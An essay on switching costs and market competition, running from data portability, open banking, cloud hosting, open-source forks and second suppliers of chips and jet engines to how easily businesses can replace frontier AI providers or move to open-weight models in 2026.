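The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right to data portability since May 2018. They can ask an organisation for the personal data they have provided to it, if it processes the data automatically on the basis of their consent or a contract. The organisation has to supply the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", normally within a month. It has to send the data directly to another provider only where this is technically feasible. The law does not require firms to make their systems compatible, and no rival has to accept the data.

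EU privacy regulators interpret "provided" data to include records of what a person did, such as a search history, but not what the firm has inferred from those records, such as a credit score or a profile of someone's tastes in music. Yet customers would often miss these inferences most. Someone who leaves a streaming service can take a list of the songs they played, but the new service has to build its own profile of their tastes before it can recommend music to them.

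In 2019 the computer scientists Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson tested the GDPR's right to data portability by sending 230 requests to organisations. The organisations returned files in many different formats, some of which did not meet the law's requirements, and some organisations confused portability with the older right to see one's data. In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the European Commission said that portability was still not used to its full potential. Even the stronger version in the Digital Markets Act, which gives outside firms continuous access to a user's data with the user's permission, has attracted few users.

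### Bank accounts

British banking shows how much more a regulator can achieve by specifying the connection itself. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that only about 3 per cent of personal customers changed bank in a year. Switching was not especially difficult by then, because since 2013 a national service had moved people's regular payments to their new bank within seven working days and redirected any sent to the old account. Most customers apparently saw too little difference between banks to bother, or did not know how much they could save.

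The CMA ordered the nine largest banks to build and pay for common interfaces under a scheme called Open Banking, which began in January 2018. Once a customer approves the connection in the bank's app, an authorised firm can read the transactions in the account or start a payment from it. The customer does not have to download or send any files. Open Banking passed ten million users in 2024, far more than the number of people known to have used the GDPR right.

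The rule has also brought new firms into the market. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), found that investment in financial technology companies rose after countries adopted open banking policies. In their British data, small businesses used open banking to form relationships with new lenders. Those lenders can see a business's actual income and spending, information that would otherwise give the business's own bank an advantage.

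Most of these services supplement a bank account rather than replace it. A budgeting app, for example, reads the account's transactions, but the customer's salary still goes to the same bank. New app-based banks such as Monzo and Starling have won many customers, but both began before the scheme, and the quality of their apps probably explains more of their growth than access to other banks' data. The large banks have lost some exclusive knowledge of their customers, and with it some power over the price of loans, but they still hold most current accounts.

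### Cloud computing

Business customers of cloud hosts have found it even harder to leave. In an investigation of the British cloud market that ended in July 2025, the CMA found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure. The CMA criticised the fees that hosts charge for moving data out, and it also found technical obstacles. A company that has built its software around one host's database or security tools may have to rewrite that software and retrain its staff to switch to another host.

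The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, deals with both problems. A host cannot require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer achieve equivalent results on the new host. Providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. Hosts may currently charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing.

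The end of exit fees will probably change less than it seems. Google, Amazon and Microsoft announced in early 2024 that they would waive data transfer fees for customers leaving altogether. If a move costs a company 100, of which 10 is the exit fee and 90 is the work of adapting its software, abolishing the fee means its host can charge only 10 less before the company would gain by leaving. The duties on interfaces could matter more, but they do not require a host to rebuild the customer's software on a competitor's system. It is too early to tell how many more customers will move.

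### Why a number travels better than data

Phone numbers are easier to move than personal data because every telephone network uses them in the same way. To move a number, the networks only need to change a record of where to send its calls, and it works as before. Personal data isn't standardized in this way. Two music services may classify songs differently, and a company's stored files may be useless without the program that reads them. Some data also concern other people, so a user who leaves a social network can't simply take everything their friends have posted.

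The customer also has little to do. In the United States, the old and new mobile carriers coordinated each transfer through a central database and usually finished it within two or three hours. As Chen and colleagues point out, no carrier could have offered this alone, because both carriers had to take part. The GDPR puts a duty only on the firm the customer is leaving. Open Banking is closer to the telephone model, with a common standard and duties on all the largest banks, which may be why so many more people use it.

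Finally, customers who can keep their number or data still need a good provider to switch to. When toll-free numbers became portable, AT&T and MCI had nearly identical physical networks, so a business could switch without getting much worse service. Mobile customers also had several established carriers to choose from. A company that leaves a cloud host may find that no rival offers the same combination of tools, even if it can easily copy its files. Someone who moved years of chat history to another AI model would have the same problem if that model was worse at the work they needed done.

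## Open-source rivals and licensed second suppliers

Customers can switch suppliers only if an alternative exists. A developer can create one by publishing a product as open-source software. For physical goods such as processors and jet engines, the maker can license a rival to produce the same product, or a large buyer can pay a rival to develop an equivalent. Such a rival is called a second supplier.

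### Linux: a free competitor to Windows

Linux is an operating system that anyone may copy free of charge. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Finland, released it in 1991, and volunteers and companies have developed it since. All of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux since 2017, and in 2019 a Microsoft engineer reported that it had overtaken Windows on Microsoft's cloud. But StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put its share of desktop computers at only about 4 per cent in 2024.

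The difference comes mostly from the programs that run on the operating system. A company that runs a website needs only a few programs, nearly all of which work on Linux, and employs technicians who can install them. An office worker needs whatever programs colleagues use, and for decades many of those ran only on Windows. Even on servers, Linux at first took customers mainly from Unix, an older and more expensive family of systems, and Windows' share of new servers was still rising in 2006.

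*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between one competitor that sets its price to maximise profit and another that gives its product away. Each product's position improves as more people use it over time, for instance because users learn it and developers write programs for it. According to Datamation's *Study Windows Will Always Top Linux*, the two economists concluded that Windows and Linux would both survive and that Windows would stay dominant in the long run, whether or not it was technically better.

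The profit-making firm has an advantage because it can cut its price to slow the free product's growth, and the free product's developers have no price to cut in response. Suppose Microsoft could charge 40 for a copy of Windows this year, but at that price enough people would switch to Linux to make Linux noticeably more useful. Microsoft would then have to charge 8 less in every later year. If hardly anyone would switch at a price of 35, Microsoft does better by giving up 5 now. Customers who would never consider Linux also pay less.

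Economists often credit Linux with restraining the price of Windows, but measurements are scarce. The clearest example is netbooks, the small, cheap laptops that became popular in 2008. Many early netbooks ran Linux, and Microsoft responded by continuing to sell an old version of Windows, XP, for them after withdrawing it from most other computers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that Microsoft received less than $15 for each netbook copy, compared with an estimated $50 to $60 for the newer Windows Vista on an ordinary computer. The gap overstates the discount because the products were different. Windows' share of American netbook sales rose from under 10 per cent in early 2008 to 96 per cent a year later. Microsoft limited the lower price to small, low-powered computers, where Linux was a real threat.

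### Android: open code, closed services

Google publishes the code of each new version of Android, its operating system for phones and tablets. Rivals can develop that code into separate systems, called forks. By July 2018 about 80 per cent of smart mobile devices ran Android, but outside China no fork had seriously competed with Google's version. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) describes how Google kept control.

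The published code covers only the basic functions of a phone. Google's own apps are proprietary, including the Play Store, where most users get all their other apps. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store on any of its phones had to install Google's search app and Chrome browser. It also had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved, even one without Google apps.

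This promise hindered Amazon when it looked for companies to make devices running Fire OS, the system it had built from Android's code. Six of the largest manufacturers refused, telling Amazon they worried that making the devices would clearly breach their contracts with Google. Google argued that Fire OS failed for several reasons, including the absence of the Play Store. But Google decided who could have the Play Store, so this explanation does little to show that forks had a fair chance.

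Android's open code also became less useful on its own. Many apps rely on functions that Google supplies through proprietary interfaces, and the gap between those interfaces and the published code widened throughout the years the case covers. Apps that relied on these interfaces did not work properly on a fork until somebody paid to adapt them.

Google's main defence was that incompatible versions of Android would splinter the market and damage its reputation. The European Commission accepted that Google could set standards for phones carrying its own apps, but objected to extending the restriction to devices that had none, and the courts upheld that objection. The Commission also acknowledged that Android had created opportunities for Google's competitors, so publishing the code had some value for them. The final ruling came in July 2026, 13 years after the first complaint, and confirmed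 a fine of about €4.1 billion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

Huawei's experience shows that open code only partly protects a company whose supplier is told to stop serving it. In 2019, American export restrictions prevented Google from providing its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using Android's open-source code, but few people outside China wanted a phone without the Play Store, and Huawei's sales abroad collapsed. The loss mattered much less in China, where people already used other app stores.

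### When owners change the terms

Forks have had more success in business software, where customers can install a copy without a phone manufacturer's cooperation. An owner can put new conditions on future versions of an open-source program but generally can't withdraw versions already published. Users can therefore keep using and developing the last open version, much as someone who has downloaded an open-weight AI model can keep running it.

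The European Commission relied on this protection when it reviewed Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, which it approved in January 2010. Sun owned MySQL, a popular open-source database. Oracle was the leading seller of proprietary databases, so it had a motive to let MySQL decline. Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal* reports the Commission's reasoning that Oracle could not remove MySQL from the market, and that any benefit from neglecting it would come slowly and would not last.

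A statement carried by CBS News called the decision wishful thinking, saying there was no reason to assume that any fork could threaten Oracle as MySQL did. It also dismissed PostgreSQL, another open-source database, because it had been around for decades without a breakthrough. VoxEU's *When a merger softens competition* likewise argued that no other company could take over MySQL's role by forking it. MySQL's owner could sell private licences to firms that wanted to build it into closed products, but a fork could offer only the public licence.

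Michael Widenius, a co-founder of MySQL, started a fork called MariaDB in 2009, which Wikipedia and several versions of Linux later adopted. In a 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, about 17 per cent of respondents used MariaDB, 40 per cent MySQL and 49 per cent PostgreSQL. The critics were right that a fork would not replace MySQL, but they badly underestimated PostgreSQL. The Commission was therefore largely right to expect that Oracle would continue to face open competition, though this came mostly from PostgreSQL, a separate product. The survey counts users, so it cannot show whether this competition lowered Oracle's prices.

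Redis, which stores frequently used data in fast memory, lost customers to a fork much more quickly. In March 2024 its owner replaced its open-source licence with two that restricted how cloud companies could sell it as a service. Former contributors announced a fork, Valkey, that same month, according to RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026). Amazon made Valkey the default for new customers of the service that had offered Redis, and Google and Oracle also introduced Valkey services, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

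The Valkey project counted 346 active contributors in 2025. By spring 2026 it had more than 70 million downloads from Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, but automated systems make many such downloads and one company may account for thousands. Percona's *Adoption Trends Through a Valkey Lens* reported that 75 per cent of the Redis users in a survey of 151 IT professionals were considering a move. But Percona sells support for Valkey, and many users who consider moving never do. Redis itself provided stronger evidence of pressure when it restored an open-source option in May 2025, though under a stricter licence than the original.

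Companies use Terraform to set up their cloud computers from written instructions. In August 2023 its maker, HashiCorp, adopted a licence that bars others from using new versions in competing products, and it has not reversed the change. Scalr's *OpenTofu vs Terraform* explains that a fork, OpenTofu, continued from the last open version and can read the same instructions. Scalr sells a competing service and recommends OpenTofu to most teams, but it concedes that those using certain features of HashiCorp's paid product should keep it.

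About 12 per cent of practitioners used OpenTofu by early 2026 and another 27 per cent were evaluating it, according to community surveys cited in the blog post *Terraform, OpenTofu and Pulumi*. The blogger still uses Terraform, out of inertia and because of the tools built around it. *OpenTofu vs Terraform* (Chizhik, 2026) adds that the work of switching depends partly on existing integrations. Each team has to decide for itself whether to adopt OpenTofu, whereas three large cloud companies chose Valkey for their customers. That probably explains much of the difference in adoption between the two forks.

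### Why Intel invited a rival, then stopped

Copying a processor is much harder than copying software, because the copier needs the design and a factory. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer in 1981, it did not want to depend on Intel alone. Abort Retry Fail's *Intel Setting the Stage* reports that IBM demanded an American second supplier, because the existing ones for this processor family, Fujitsu and Siemens, were foreign. Intel agreed to a ten-year technology exchange with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), starting in 1982. A legal text in AMD's *Form 10-Q* explains that such arrangements could include a tape of the chip's design, so the second supplier did not have to work out the design from finished chips.

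*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a seller may gain from a rival even when no customer demands one. Buyers of some products face setup costs before the product is of any use, such as the cost of designing a computer around a processor. Once a buyer has paid these costs, the seller can raise the price. A buyer who expects this may never start, and a promise to keep prices low is hard to believe. Licensing a rival makes the promise believable because the seller will then face competition.

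Suppose a processor is worth 50 a year to a computer maker for two years and costs 10 a year to produce. If Intel is the only supplier in the second year, it charges 50. If AMD supplies the chip too, competition pushes the price down to 10. The table shows the most the computer maker would pay in the first year, depending on what it expects in the second, and Intel's profit over both years.

| Setup cost | Supplier in year two | Highest first-year price | Intel's total profit |
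|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Intel only | 30 | 60 |
| 20 | Intel and AMD | 70 | 60 |
| 70 | Intel only | −20 | 10, if Intel can pay customers to buy |
| 70 | Intel and AMD | 20 | 10 |

With the small setup cost, Intel doesn't need a rival, because it can compensate the buyer just as well by lowering its opening price. With the large setup cost and no rival, Intel would have to pay the computer maker 20 to take the chip, and that offer would attract people who only wanted the payment. If Intel can't safely pay buyers, it can sell the chip only if AMD is there as a rival, in which case it earns 10.

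The same reasoning may explain why Intel stopped. In 1985 it introduced the 386, a much more powerful processor, and refused to let AMD make it. Under their contract, each company earned points for the products it offered and spent them on the other's products. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* compares this system to frequent flyer miles. In a statement quoted in Vice's *The subtext of the trademark battle over Intel's numbers*, Intel said that by 1987 AMD had nothing acceptable to exchange. Intel did let IBM make some of the 386 chips for its own computers.

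By then buyers had already invested heavily in software for Intel's processors. IBM had also lost much of its influence, since Compaq had brought out a 386 computer in 1986 without waiting for IBM to do so. Intel therefore no longer needed a second supplier to reassure customers. AMD took the dispute to arbitration. Slater's *AMD Awarded 386 Rights* reports that the arbitrator found in 1990 that the exchange agreement did not entitle AMD to the 386 design, but awarded it rights to the chip anyway in 1992. AMD had started selling its own version in 1991, more than five years after Intel's, which shows that a licence covering one generation of a product stops protecting buyers once they need the next.

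### The Air Force pays for a second engine

In the 1970s the US Air Force depended on one company, Pratt & Whitney, for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 fighters. Pratt's engine, the F100, was powerful but sometimes stalled in flight, and the Air Force and Pratt argued over who should pay for repairs. The Air Force decided to develop an alternative with General Electric (GE), which already had a suitable design from its work on a bomber. According to Bolkcom (2006), *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, the government spent over $376 million on GE's engine and $600 million on improving Pratt's so that it could compete.

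In February 1984 the Air Force gave GE 75 per cent of the engine order for the following year and Pratt the rest. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. It still judged the split reasonable, because the Air Force expected later savings, more responsive suppliers and protection against a halt in production.

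*The Air Force and the Great Engine War* records that Pratt quickly cut its prices and offered improvements sooner than it had led the Air Force to expect, and that it later charged much less for warranties. GE became more guarded with information, and Air Force auditors found problems with quality assurance at its plant. For the next year's order, the Air Force reduced GE's share to 54 per cent. If it had replaced Pratt with GE entirely, it could not have put pressure on GE in this way.

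How much money this saved is disputed. Bolkcom cites estimates of $4 billion in savings, or 21 per cent of costs over 20 years, compared with continuing to use the old F100. These were Air Force projections from the 1980s, and some of the gain must have come from the $600 million spent on the F100, since that money could have improved the engine without a competitor. Pratt later said there was no evidence of any savings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* argues that the main goal was a more reliable engine, which the Air Force got.

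Research on missiles suggests that a second supplier is worth paying for only in some cases. *Second Sourcing* (Riordan and Sappington, 1989) found that, in theory, a second supplier would often do more harm than good, partly because a firm that expects to share production has less to gain from developing a better design. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech thesis, found that all four missile programmes it examined lost money from having two suppliers.

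Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, found no savings from a second supplier for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, a second supplier lowered unit costs by the seventh year, before counting the expense of transferring the technology. The government does not choose which programmes get a second supplier at random. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that it tended to add one after the original supplier had shown quality problems. After correcting for this, he estimated that second suppliers did reduce costs.

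### What made the threat of replacement credible

A dominant supplier faces little pressure from a rival that exists only in theory. GE had an engine that the Air Force could test in its own aircraft, and Valkey began with experienced Redis developers. By contrast, everyone's legal right to fork MySQL did little by itself to constrain Oracle. Unless developers keep fixing faults and adding features, an alternative falls further behind the original every year.

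Customers also need the services around the product. Amazon and Google could move customers to Valkey because they already ran the servers and billing. Amazon had no such advantage with Fire OS, because Google controlled the main app store and had contracts with the manufacturers. A company that publishes its product can therefore keep most of its power if it retains control of the parts that users need.

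Keeping up takes money, and the people who benefit from an alternative don't always pay for it. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, which made sense because IBM sold computers and services that used Linux. MariaDB's main commercial backer struggled to build a business on the fork. The company went public in 2022 at a value of about $670 million, and a private equity firm bought it two years later for about $37 million. For engines, the size of the order also matters. An Air Force official told Congress that two suppliers made sense for 3,000 fighter engines but probably not for 50 transport plane engines.

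The US military later planned to buy more than 2,400 F-35s for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and Congress initially funded a second engine for that fighter too. In 2010 GAO estimated that finishing the GE engine and buying from both companies might cost another $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion. Under certain assumptions, the government would recover this if competition saved 10.1 to 12.6 per cent over the life of the programme, a smaller saving than the Air Force had projected for the F-16. Congress still ended the funding in 2011, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*. Five years earlier, Bolkcom had pointed out that a second engine was politically difficult because its costs were immediate and its benefits were a decade away.

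## How easily customers can replace a frontier AI provider today

The most a provider can charge an existing customer depends on the best rival's price, how much worse the rival's service is, and the cost of switching. For frontier AI at the end of 2026, there is enough evidence on each for a rough estimate. Most of it concerns businesses that use models through an API, because researchers can observe what those businesses pay and how much they use. There is much less evidence on people who use chatbots privately.

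### A concentrated market with an unstable lead

At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90 per cent of the enterprise market, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The firm's latest report, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, draws on a September survey of about 400 people who make spending decisions at American companies. It estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on language model APIs rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 per cent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

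Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. On Menlo's figures, the three firms alone contribute about 2,800 to the index for 2025 and about 4,100 for 2026. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The market leader has changed quickly. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gives earlier Menlo figures, in which OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32 per cent. Another venture capital firm, a16z, found OpenAI in the lead around the end of 2025. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent, though rivals were gaining.

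Payment records are harder to dispute than surveys. Ramp, which handles expenses for American businesses, publishes the percentage of its customers that pay each AI company. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on this measure in May 2026, by 41 to 39 per cent, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the figures for October as 44.8 and 40.6 per cent. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had reached 6.3 per cent, up 2.2 points in one month.

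In a market growing this fast, a provider can lose share without losing any customers. Menlo estimates that businesses' total spending on AI rose from $33 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $177 billion in September 2026. If spending on APIs grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half. The changes in share therefore show that new spending is open to competition, but not that existing customers are free to leave.

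Switching among the three leaders also does little for a customer who objects to something they have in common, a limit of competition that Hirschman warned about. Brookings notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build competing products with its models, and that Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on developing competing models. A software company that one of them cuts off can switch to another with equally capable models, but all three may enforce such terms.

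### Whether customers actually move

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach models from many companies through one API, so switching models may take only a one-line code change. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter's records to study new model releases. Use of a new model rises quickly and levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly take work from competing models, while others mainly attract new users. Many apps use several models at once. Fradkin concluded that customers see real differences between models, which leaves providers some power over price.

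OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching, so they probably switch providers more than most AI customers do. OpenRouter is also small. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put the usage they studied there at just under 1 per cent of the market.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues added records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They too found frequent turnover among the leading models, and no model that was best for everything. But most firms mainly used one model. The proportion using several had grown, which Demirer and colleagues thought was more consistent with experimentation than with a lasting division of work between models.

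The same study made a preliminary estimate that, in the short run, usage falls by slightly more than 10 per cent when the price rises by 10 per cent, an elasticity just above one. A response this small suggests that customers don't regard rival models as interchangeable, at least within the few weeks or months that a short-run estimate covers. If they did, a provider that raised its price alone would lose nearly all of them. Over a longer period, more customers would have time to test an alternative.

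Ramp's figures suggest that many businesses already have a second provider. In October, 56.8 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for AI of some kind, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. Having an account with a second provider makes it much easier to test that provider's models and to switch quickly. But a firm may pay for Claude for its programmers and ChatGPT for everyone else, so the second provider couldn't necessarily take over the first one's work immediately.

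The ability to leave probably matters most when a few large customers have it. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In Emerson's terms, such a customer and its provider depend on each other. The median business on Ramp spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, and losing it would make no noticeable difference to either company. Large customers' ability to leave gives small customers some protection as long as everyone pays the same list price, but not where large customers negotiate privately.

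### What a customer has to rebuild

Some of the work of switching providers has almost disappeared. Many providers and hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI established, so a developer can often redirect software to another model within minutes. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, lets a company connect a tool such as its calendar or customer database once and use it with models from several providers.

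A company's prompts, the written instructions it gives a model, are also easy to copy, but they may not work as well with another model. Suppose a retailer has spent months adjusting its prompts until a model handles refunds correctly. Another model may interpret the same words differently, so the retailer has to test it on past cases and correct any errors. This is a modest job for a single chatbot but a large one for a company with hundreds of automated tasks. Companies that have kept a good set of test cases have much less work to do.

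Fine-tuned versions of closed models are harder to move because the provider normally keeps the altered weights. The customer can take its training examples to a rival but has to pay for the training again and check the result. Few companies face this problem so far. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese account of the Menlo report, only 10 per cent of AI developers train a model further, up from 6 per cent in 2025.

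Chatbots increasingly store facts about their users, such as a person's job or preferred style of writing. Users can move some of this to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by asking the old chatbot to write down what it remembers and pasting the answer into Claude. This works reasonably well for a page of personal facts, but it relies on the old chatbot's summary, which may leave things out. Developers who let a provider manage memory for their apps have a harder time. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the software company Mozilla.ai, says they can't easily search, edit or export particular facts.

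The newest form of lock-in comes from agents, models that work through many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser. An agent typically writes out a long chain of reasoning before it acts, and works better if it can refer back to it later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt this reasoning. The developer can store the encrypted text and send it back to the same provider, but can't read it or give it to another company's model. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning between steps and condense long histories automatically.

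Mozilla.ai is developing a product for managing models from different providers, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious. Encrypted reasoning ties a customer to a provider mainly during a task. The customer can start the next task with a rival, though the rival will encrypt its reasoning too. Providers also have a reason for encryption besides lock-in. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason to hide the raw reasoning, which rivals could otherwise train on.

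The software around an agent, often called a harness, may keep customers with one provider for longer. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens when it makes a mistake. Providers train their models to work with their own harnesses, and the models often do worse in a general-purpose one. A company that has built its agents on one provider's platform may therefore have to redesign them to get good results from a rival's model.

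However, companies do not always buy the platform and the model from the same provider. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main agent platform. OpenAI had 33 per cent of them, Google 24 per cent and Anthropic 11 per cent. Anthropic's share is low for the company that leads in API spending on Menlo's figures. Presumably, many businesses run Anthropic's models on another company's platform. These businesses can change the model without rebuilding everything around it.

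### How far behind the open models are

How useful open-weight models are as an alternative depends on how far they lag behind closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. For every day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would have averaged six months if Epoch had required the open model to score higher. The same kind of measure gave an average gap of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

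The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its own tests, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December and matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February in computer security. In April, CAISI had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in computer security, with the larger gap on longer tasks.

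*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent paper to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had first reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was released on 1 December and was 177 days behind.

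| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Computer security | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Overall index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
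| Raschka | Overall index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |

These figures may well be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hardly affects a customer choosing between products on sale but matters a great deal for the power that comes from superior capability.

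The gap also varies widely by task, as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 shows. When it appeared in July, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that it nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. In professional work such as reports and analysis, it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Companies that sell the models ran most of these tests.

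Government testers found a much larger difference in computer security. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the leading closed models did so in 20 cases on average. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in this field. It also found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

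If the gap is three months, a customer who switches gets roughly the quality that the best closed model offered three months earlier. This makes almost no difference for summarising emails, which last summer's models already did well. It could matter a great deal to a company whose programmers get noticeably more done with each new model. The same gap also matters more when models are improving faster.

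### What open models cost and who uses them

Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Menlo's average prices for September 2026 show a gap of about 80 per cent, with open models at $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones at $0.70. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The discount is smaller near the frontier. Mozilla puts the price of September's best open model 40 per cent below the closed leader's, and Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

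At Menlo's average prices, a company that uses a trillion tokens a year would pay $700,000 for closed models or $130,000 for open ones. If the company knows this and still stays with a closed provider, it must value the better quality and the avoided cost of moving at a combined $570,000 a year or more. The real figure would depend on which models it compared, since the averages cover many different products.

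Many companies stay with their provider. In Menlo's survey, open models' share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent because they became much cheaper. The earlier study by Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens had remained below 30 per cent despite their lower prices. In a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the economists took this as a sign that models differ in ways that measures of intelligence don't capture.

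Mozilla's survey of developers suggests some of those differences. More developers used open models (79 per cent) than closed ones (71 per cent), but projects with open models reached customers less often. The obstacles developers named most were the cost of computing power (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent). Only 17 per cent said that the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but these answers do not help its case.

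Open models can restrain a closed provider even if only a minority of its customers would leave. Cursor built its programming tool largely on Anthropic's models, then had to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. It has since developed a model from a Chinese open-weight one, using some computing power from Fireworks, an American host. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. By contrast, it says, nobody had used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work.

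The alternative is usually a Chinese model. Chinese models account for 89 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models, and Kimi alone accounts for 61 per cent. Much of the money may go to American hosts, but those hosts still depend on Chinese developers for newer models. Some government departments and their contractors can't use Chinese models, so their relevant alternative is Amazon's Ergo, where the gap is twice as long.

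### Nadella's case for swappable models

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay urging every company to make its AI models replaceable. A blog post, climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), reproduces part of it. Nadella fears that models will absorb the expertise of the companies that use them and make it available to everyone, leaving a few AI developers with most of the profit. He advises companies to keep what they learn outside the model, in their own records, private tests and training environments. His test is whether a company can replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up. He also predicts that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" a few models taking all the value.

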